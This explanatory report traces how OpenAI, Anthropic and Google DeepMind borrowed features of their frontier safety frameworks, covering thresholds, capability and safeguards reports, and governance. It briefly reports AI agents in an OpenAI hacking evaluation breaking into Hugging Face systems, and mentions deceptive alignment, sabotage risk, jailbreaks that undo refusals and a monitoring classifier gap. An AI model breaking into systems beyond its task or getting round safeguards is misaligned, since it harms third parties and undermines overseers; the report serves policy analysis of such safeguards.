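# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Borrowed Safety Framework Features from One Another

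## The three frameworks and their versions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests its models for and which safeguards those risks require. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. Other developers have since written their own. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including these three, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

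The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and Anthropic (2026) still calls the RSP voluntary. Lawmakers have meanwhile built on them: according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. (GovAI is a research institute for AI policy.)

The three policies are similar in structure and often in vocabulary. The developers may have copied one another, but they could also draw on texts by evaluators, governments and industry bodies, some of which preceded the frameworks, and they are now subject to some of the same laws. Telling these explanations apart depends partly on when each document appeared and partly on knowing what a framework does.

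### From a named danger to a release decision

All three developers name a danger, define a capability threshold (the level of ability at which a model would make that danger serious), test their models for that ability, apply safeguards to any model that has it, and then decide on release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) presents the core of this sequence as common to such frameworks, and describes itself as informed by a broader conversation about them.

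OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that terrorists without state backing could carry out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model crosses OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a close counterpart, which covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

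Both companies also have a more demanding threshold for new weapons. OpenAI's, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or a model that can run the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without a human. Anthropic's covers a model that a well-funded team could use in place of a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

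An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages in the development of a weapon, from the idea through acquisition, magnification and formulation to release. They include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes and check whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online. Most of this testing is automatic, and a score set in advance signals that the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result leaves doubt, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as a laboratory study with human participants or red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards.

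OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a finished model.

If the model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it outside the company. The company might train the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), monitor use to catch people who get past the refusals, or limit access to trusted users. Anthropic's equivalent protections include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content) and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks.

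Safeguards on use do little if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. Both companies therefore pair these safeguards with security controls on the weights.

The bioweapons case is mainly one of misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the model helps. The other main route to harm is misalignment, in which the model itself acts against the intentions of its developer or user. OpenAI assesses the two separately because they need different protections. Vetting customers does little to stop a model that causes harm on its own initiative, but restricting the model's permissions and monitoring its actions might. At the High level in biology, OpenAI requires only security measures and safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards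 against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a 2026 incident that made the concern about misalignment concrete, in which AI agents running one of the company's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

In the last step, staff write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and a committee judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. OpenAI may start work on safeguards before it formally decides whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example from June 2025, when the company's models were approaching the High threshold in biology and it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider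 testing and additional security.

Developers also need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Some versions of the RSP tie this to effective compute, a measure of training scale that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, using three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

### Who runs each framework

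Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to train or release as a result. They then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the risk assessment.

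The RSP's vocabulary has changed more than the other two frameworks' has. The first version centered on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a term that covered both classes of model and the safeguards they needed. In October 2024 Anthropic confined the term to safeguards and introduced "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that call for them. The 2026 versions keep thresholds but loosen the requirements that apply when a model crosses one. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

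At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without its participation, so the group has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

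OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as the threshold at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the threshold at which it could open unprecedented ones. High requires adequate safeguards before deployment, while Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI dropped the scale's "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they had played no part in its work under the framework.

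Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The first version set CCLs in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

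Before launching a model externally that has reached a relevant CCL, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that Google DeepMind has reduced the risk to a manageable level. It is less clear who signs off than at the other two companies. According to a secondhand outline in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body approves the safety case before broad deployment. The FSF had no governance section until version 3.1, and the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that section as thin.

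### Versions from 2023 to 2026

The dates below come from the developers' own documents. These are mainly the version lists that Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind keep on their websites, and the dated texts of OpenAI's framework, starting with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| Date | Version | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Introduces AI Safety Levels |
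| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI's first version |
| 17 May 2024 | FSF 1.0 | Introduces Critical Capability Levels |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; adds Capability and Safeguards Reports |
| 4 February 2025 | FSF 2.0 | Covers deceptive alignment (a model hiding its aims) as well as misuse |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Adds a weapons threshold concerning state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
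| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Reduces the scale to High and Critical; adds Research Categories |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Narrows the insider threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 22 September 2025 | FSF 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation; extends the treatment of misalignment |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Full rewrite; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
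| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.1 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold again; changes the rules on risk reports |

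As of early December 2026, the latest known versions are Anthropic's RSP 3.4, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1. Anthropic's framework has had nine versions, Google DeepMind's four and OpenAI's two, but these counts are a poor measure of how much each company changed its approach. RSP 2.2 amended a single footnote, while OpenAI's one revision reorganised the whole framework.

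The order of the rewrites matters more. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after RSP 2.0 and ten weeks after FSF 2.0, so its staff could have read both. These dates show only that OpenAI had the opportunity to borrow. No later version is known, so the framework is not much use as evidence of what OpenAI took from others after that month.

On 28 May 2026, however, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document's topics include harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have included a feature in this document more because of the law than because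 a competitor had it. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its RSP.

OpenAI is preparing a successor to version 2. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model then under development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company committed to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better cover safeguards during training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress of a document that dated mostly from 2023.

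On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The company had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But the conditions it applied to Astra match those of April 2025 almost word for word, so it seems not to have made the update by then.

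## What counts as evidence of borrowing

OpenAI's staff had the chance to read both rival frameworks before they rewrote their own in April 2025. That is only weak evidence of borrowing, because two frameworks can come to resemble each other for four different reasons.

Safety frameworks can share an element for four reasons. In direct borrowing, one developer takes the element from another's framework. With a shared template, several developers draw on the same outside text, which might come from an evaluator, a government or an industry body. Under legal pressure, a statute or an official code requires the element of every developer it covers. In independent invention, developers with the same problem reach the same answer separately.

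OpenAI may offer a case of independent invention. In an update for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board's first case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). By OpenAI's account, the board had some features of an RSP, though it ruled on releases and not on training.

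A developer originates an element when it is the first to publish it in a safety framework, even if someone else invented it. Anthropic originated the responsible scaling policy in this sense, but its announcement credited ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, with "originating and spearheading" the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, in turn credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design. Publication dates are still worth establishing because anyone can check them, whereas the conversations in which people invent things leave few public records.

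### Evidence from strong to weak

An acknowledgement in a framework's text is the strongest evidence of borrowing, since the company that wrote it knows what it used. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI links its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's RSP. It also says that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide whether to track a danger. A comparison of only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have missed Meta as a source of those criteria.

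Other acknowledgements are vaguer. FSF 1.0 says that a broader conversation informed the framework, and lists a UK government paper, METR's post and pages by Anthropic and OpenAI. The list shows that Google DeepMind knew of the other two frameworks, but it does not link any element to a source. OpenAI's beta is even harder to interpret, because it praises other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies but links the phrase to METR's post, not to Anthropic's policy. A missing acknowledgement proves very little, since no rule requires companies to cite their sources.

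The next kind of evidence is near-identical wording. Anthropic's RSP 1.0 separates the risks of "active use" of a powerful model, which call for deployment measures, from the risks of "merely possessing" one, which call for containment measures. Three months later, OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework matched deployment mitigations to risks from "active use" and containment measures to risks from "possession". Two companies could easily both distinguish use from theft, but they are less likely to both choose the label "containment" and define it by possession.

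The passages on harmful manipulation match more closely. In April 2026, Google DeepMind called its manipulation threshold exploratory and wrote that it is "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". Six weeks later, in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also called its approach exploratory and described its risk tier in the same words, without the comma. The law probably explains why OpenAI covers manipulation there, but not why the wording matches. OpenAI seems to have copied it, unless both companies took it from a third text.

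Two developers could publish identical sentences without having read each other's frameworks if both used the same third text. In 2023, METR was offering developers sample language for each component of a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and it later released a whole example framework into the public domain, with placeholders to fill in (METR, 2025).

A shared word is not evidence of borrowing if it means something different in each framework. OpenAI has called its risk categories "Tracked" since December 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in April 2026, but the terms refer to different things. A Tracked Category is an area of risk, such as cybersecurity, with High and Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind's equivalent is a risk domain. A Tracked Capability Level is a single threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below its main ones to cover harm that is significant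 but not severe. OpenAI tracks a category only if it could lead to severe harm, so the lesser harms covered by Google DeepMind's new levels would not be enough to put a category on OpenAI's list.

Matching structure is weaker evidence of borrowing than matching wording, because the developers had common outlines to work from. In May 2023, before any of the three frameworks existed, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) set out the basic sequence: test a model for dangerous capabilities, use the results in a risk assessment, and base decisions about training, release and security on that assessment. Staff from all three developers co-wrote the paper. *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues), co-written by staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of models.

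The British government then supplied its own outline when, ahead of its 2023 summit, it asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling" (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). All three developers replied (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*), and OpenAI's reply has nine headed sections. When Google DeepMind published FSF 1.0 in May 2024, it used the government's phrase, presenting its approach as a way to put "Responsible Capability Scaling" into practice.

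In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, later counted 12 that had done so and saw a growing consensus. Because so many frameworks share the same outline, the fact that two of them set thresholds, test for them and add safeguards is almost no evidence that one developer borrowed from the other. A structural match would be stronger evidence if the feature were arbitrary, so that a developer could easily have done it another way.

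Order of publication is the weakest evidence. It rules out copying from a text that did not yet exist, but a draft can exist long before it is published. The RSP drew on METR's ideas but was published a week before METR's own account of them, so the order of publication was the reverse of the order of influence.

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced that a new team would develop a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The team's list of dangers (persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that replicate and adapt on their own) is close to the four categories of OpenAI's December beta. The beta came out three months after RSP 1.0, which seems like ample time to copy, but there is no public information on how much of the October plan OpenAI had worked out before the RSP appeared.

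OpenAI knew about responsible scaling policies by then. In its summit update, OpenAI said it had avoided the name because a model's capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. The distinction is smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's definition of "scaling" in RSP 1.0 includes algorithmic improvements. A different name is therefore poor evidence of independence.

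The companies can also exchange ideas before publishing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose core mandates include helping industry, government and researchers share information. The forum's work on safety frameworks relies heavily on its members' expertise, according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had started a working group there on how developers could confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities to one another. METR was consulting "several parties" about responsible scaling policies when it published its post. An employee could hear of an idea through any of these channels and write it into a draft months before either company published its version. The developer that publishes first may just have had a quicker approval process.

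### Where the definition of severe harm came from

A framework has to define how bad an outcome must be to fall within its scope. Anthropic and OpenAI both set this threshold using a number of deaths and a sum of money, and their figures are nearly the same.

| Date | Text | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Tens of thousands of deaths | Economic or environmental damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
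| September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |

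Legal requirements do not explain the match. The last row comes from a document OpenAI wrote to meet such requirements, and the sum there is hundreds of times smaller. OpenAI also notes in that document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

Two companies might well choose the same units independently, since risk thresholds typically measure harm in terms such as deaths and economic damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The matching amounts are harder to attribute to coincidence. A developer could defend tens of billions of dollars, or a trillion, as the threshold for catastrophe, yet the first four texts all say hundreds of billions.

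The oldest of them, the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, had 21 authors, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, and Christiano, whose work Anthropic names as a model for the RSP. The paper also counted risks as extreme if they involved social and political disruption, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of governments. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI kept that criterion in its definition. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it meant direct damage and excluded broader social processes in which AI may play an indirect role.

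Anthropic's RSP 1.0 gives the same sum of money as the paper, but its figure for deaths is "thousands" where the paper's is "tens of thousands". OpenAI's beta has the sum of money but no figure for deaths. When OpenAI added one in April 2025, it chose Anthropic's "thousands", so its framework now had the two figures that first appeared together in RSP 1.0.

The rest of OpenAI's sentence seems to come from its own beta. Both OpenAI versions count serious injury as well as death and specify "economic" damage, whereas Anthropic does neither. OpenAI probably revised its old definition, so it can have taken at most one word from Anthropic there.

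A shared template best explains the definition. The paper is unusual as a template because the developers' staff helped write it, but it belonged to no single company and came before all three frameworks. OpenAI may still have taken the money figure from RSP 1.0 in 2023, since its beta framework echoes that document's language on containment and deployment. But the paper, which had two OpenAI authors, is an equally plausible source.

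Direct borrowing of "thousands" is plausible but not established. OpenAI's staff knew Anthropic's framework by 2025 and credited it elsewhere in version 2 of their own, but not for this definition. "Thousands" is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants to replace "many" with something firmer.

Google DeepMind had the closest ties to the paper but used its figures least. Ten of the 21 authors worked there, and eight of those ten are credited in FSF 1.0. Yet neither that version nor FSF 3.1 defines severe harm with a number.

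## Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards

OpenAI openly links one feature to Anthropic, the use of two internal reports. A Capability Report covers what a model can do and how close it is to a capability threshold. A Safeguards Report covers the model's protections and the evidence that they are strong enough. Anthropic introduced both in RSP 2.0 in October 2024, and OpenAI had its own versions six months later.

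### What came before

Neither company started out with this pair of reports. Under RSP 1.0, Anthropic relied on tests it specified in advance, which its board was supposed to approve. By October 2024 Anthropic had found this impractical. A fixed test could miss a risk that nobody had foreseen, or flag a model that was far from dangerous, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them.

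Anthropic staff seem to have written at least one Capability Report before the policy required any. When RSP 2.0 took effect, the company listed the ways it had fallen short of the old policy. In some evaluations, it had not used basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic said its "internal Capability Report" disclosed these limitations. The report may therefore have begun as a practice that the new policy made compulsory.

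In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned a scorecard instead. OpenAI would grade each model twice in each of four risk categories, as low, medium, high or critical. For the first grade, staff would test the model without protections, including versions they had trained further for the kind of misuse in question. For the second, they would run the same evaluations on the protected model.

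The first grade determined how much security the model needed. OpenAI could release the model only if the second grade was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was "high" or below. The team in charge of the scorecard would send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, and independent outsiders would audit the evaluations.

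In the change log of version 2, OpenAI called this re-running of capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". It did not explain why, but the rest of the document makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose an unprotected model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, and the protected version refuses all but five. The danger would seem almost gone, but one jailbreak that works on every question would bring back most of the 80 answers. The second score measures how the model responds to the test's own prompts, and is little evidence of how hard its refusals are to get around.

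OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in the beta. It intended to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation as well as before, so testers could have included the jailbreaks they knew about. That still leaves out attacks that nobody has found yet and safeguards outside the model. Running a set of questions in a laboratory doesn't test the investigators who review flagged accounts or the identity checks that keep banned customers from returning.

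Version 2 measures safeguards separately. OpenAI's examples include how much effort red-teamers need for a successful attack, how long staff take to patch a known jailbreak, and whether testers can open a given number of accounts without detection. The scorecard had also encouraged people to think of a safeguard as something that moves a model down a level. In version 2, a model with High capability stays High regardless of its safeguards, which change only the remaining risk. According to the change log, reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

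### Anthropic's procedure from October 2024

RSP 2.0 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the existing safeguards. When a model is notably more capable than the last fully tested one, staff must show that it is unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make after training.

Anthropic sets four requirements for that argument. Staff map the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and argue that they have not missed an important one. They run tests that could show the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain why it failed them, because a badly built test can make a capable model look weak. They try to get the model's best performance, using versions without safety training, because an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it. Finally, they forecast informally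 whether more training or better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests.

The findings go into the Capability Report, which must make an "affirmative case" that the threshold is far enough away and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds. If they choose to deploy, they first send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Internal and external experts also comment on the report. By default, Anthropic uses their comments to improve later assessments, but when the stakes are high it expects to seek them before the decision.

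If staff cannot make the case that a model has not passed a threshold, Anthropic acts as though it has. In a footnote, the company accepts that it could be unable to rule this out for a substantial period, even for models that are not demonstrably near a threshold.

The model then needs stronger safeguards, and staff write a Safeguards Report for each standard the threshold requires. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, RSP 2.0 requires both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, against misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, against theft of the weights. Each report must argue that Anthropic meets the relevant standard.

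On deployment, for instance, staff must show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. They must also show that Anthropic would quickly find and fix a new jailbreak, and state in advance what evidence would confirm that the system is working within the accepted range of risk. If the model also runs on a partner's platform, they must document how it meets the same criteria there.

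The same two executives decide whether to approve the Safeguards Reports and inform the same two bodies. Anthropic must review and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Before deployment, it must also run a further capability assessment to confirm that the model does not need the next level of safeguards. If Anthropic cannot show that the safeguards are adequate, it restricts deployment and further scaling.

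Anthropic said the two reports would gather all the evidence in one place, giving decision-makers a more complete picture of the risk and reviewers something definite to comment on. It also said its new way of assessing models and safeguards was inspired by safety case methods, which other industries developed long before AI companies adopted them.

### OpenAI's procedure from April 2025

For OpenAI's version, staff first compare scores on its automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds". They then compile the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

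OpenAI asks the group to base its decision on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were, and not on the scores alone. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and take no further action.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff list the plausible ways its planned deployment could cause severe harm. They identify safeguards against each, then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. This process replaces the second run of the capability tests.

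The Safeguards Report matches each route to harm with the safeguards against it, gives the evidence that they work, and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place. Staff must also note any important limits to the information in the report. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A finished Safeguards Report can also exempt later models from review, because the framework applies to a deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, so it can use one report for several models until a change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, makes the report out of date.

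### What OpenAI took and what it changed

OpenAI's acknowledgement is a one-sentence footnote: "our adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP." The context suggests that OpenAI drew on Anthropic's framework, although "parallels" alone could describe two companies that had reached the same idea separately. OpenAI attached the footnote, which begins "For example", to a sentence about what it had learned from work on safety frameworks across the field, including "updated frameworks from industry peers".

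Two details in the footnote support the same conclusion. OpenAI writes "Capability Reports" there, which is Anthropic's usual form, but writes "Capabilities Report" almost everywhere else in the document. The footnote also links to RSP 2.1, which was only 15 days old when OpenAI published. Anthropic had used that version to correct an error in RSP 2.0, which mistakenly named the Capability Report in the instruction to share the documents behind a safeguards decision. OpenAI's staff evidently had Anthropic's current text on hand, although the pair of reports had been public for six months by then.

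OpenAI did not borrow everything in its two reports, however. When it announced version 2, it described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'" and presented only the Safeguards Reports as an addition. It had been publishing its capability test results since GPT-4o, well before RSP 2.0. OpenAI seems to have taken from Anthropic the division into two documents, their names, and the idea that safeguards need a written case of their own. The new Safeguards Report replaced the old scorecard's second grade.

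OpenAI also changed much of what surrounds the two documents.

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task of the capability document | Argue that the threshold is far enough away | Compile test results and notes on how to read them |
| Unclear evidence | Anthropic acts as though the model has passed the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group can order deeper research and judges on all the evidence |
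| Safeguards documents | One for each required safeguard | One for a deployment's planned safeguards, which later deployments can reuse |
| Standard for safeguards | Meet a named standard, such as ASL-3 | "Sufficiently minimize" the residual risk |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision and the report before the company goes ahead | Can require reports and reverse decisions |
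| Renewal | At least once a year | When the deployment changes materially or a safeguard seems to be failing |
| Promise to the public | Summaries of both reports when Anthropic deploys a model | Test results and reasoning for major deployments; safeguards too for models beyond High |

The most important change is in how unclear evidence is handled. Anthropic's rule specifies what staff must do when they cannot decide, even though this is inconvenient for the company. OpenAI left that decision to the judgement of its advisory group, which can be cautious, though the text does not require it.

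OpenAI's standard for safeguards is also looser. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which could cover a wide range of risks. But OpenAI has to estimate the remaining risk, while RSP 2.0 only requires Anthropic to check whether its safeguards meet a standard. If a company wrote its standard badly, it could satisfy every item and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic began assessing the remaining risk directly in 2026.

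### Google DeepMind's nearest counterparts

Google DeepMind's framework uses neither name, and its closest equivalent to a Capability Report is a published document. Google releases model cards for its Gemini models, which briefly describe each model's purpose, performance and limitations. For leading models, the cards also summarize the tests against Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). With Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the company began publishing a longer, separate report on the results under its Frontier Safety Framework.

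Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019, before any of the frameworks existed, and the practice spread through the industry. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic included model cards in the basic safeguards required for all its models. If anyone borrowed here, Anthropic took the idea from Google, years before either company had a safety framework.

Google DeepMind's counterpart to a Safeguards Report is its safety case, which serves much the same purpose. Any developer that sets thresholds has to record whether a model has reached them and whether its protections are sufficient, so having these documents does not amount to adopting Anthropic's approach. Google DeepMind did not use Anthropic's names for the reports, has not credited Anthropic with the idea, and did not create two matching documents that go through the same approval. Anthropic itself drew on safety case methods, so a common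 source is more likely than direct borrowing.

### The reports in use

Anthropic first applied its rule on unclear evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It therefore activated the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security.

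Anthropic published two reports that roughly corresponded to the two internal documents. The system card, a long report that accompanies a release, covered what Claude Opus 4 could do. A separate report on the activation of ASL-3 covered the protections, which included real-time classifiers, jailbreak bounties and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Outsiders could see the structure of the argument and much of the evidence, but they could not compare the published reports with the Capability and Safeguards Reports that the executives had approved, because Anthropic had promised only summaries of those.

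RSP 2.0 defined a Safeguards Report as covering the "planned implementation" of safeguards and their "expected effectiveness". Such a report can be sound on the day executives approve it and still miss a protection that later stops working, or that never fully worked. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had taken eleven months to notice, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A gap of that length could also fall entirely between two annual reviews.

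OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released the day after version 2 came out, were the first to go through the new procedure. OpenAI reported in their system card that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found that neither model reached High in any category. Their review tested only the capability half of the process, since a model below High does not need a Safeguards Report.

The second half followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. Anthropic's rule would have required this approach, which OpenAI's own framework left optional.

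OpenAI reported on both capabilities and safeguards in a single system card. It described safeguards including a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a reasoning model then judged whether the answer was acceptable. OpenAI also reported how the safeguards had performed in tests, but it did not publish the advisory group's own papers. It reserves the right to summarise or redact what it publishes, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

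The company has kept to this format. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and describes safeguards adapted to what each model can do. A month later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. In practice, OpenAI now responds to uncertainty about a model's capabilities much as Anthropic's 2024 rule requires, though it has not written such a rule into its framework. Borrowing might explain this, but competition over reputations or ordinary caution about biological and cyber attacks might explain it equally well.

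Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro covers each of the framework's risk areas and concludes that the model had reached none of the CCLs. The framework therefore did not require a safety case, and the report is mainly about capabilities. It describes which tests the company ran and how it interpreted the results, but does not show what a Google DeepMind safety case would contain. The timing of Google's publications has also varied. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, when outsiders were already using the model.

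### Risk Reports replace the pair

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to make the central claim of a Capability Report. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, which analysed the kind of danger it would have had to address if the model had crossed the threshold.

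RSP 3.0 followed two weeks later and generalised that approach. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. The report describes the threats the company considers, the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic then has to estimate the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it.

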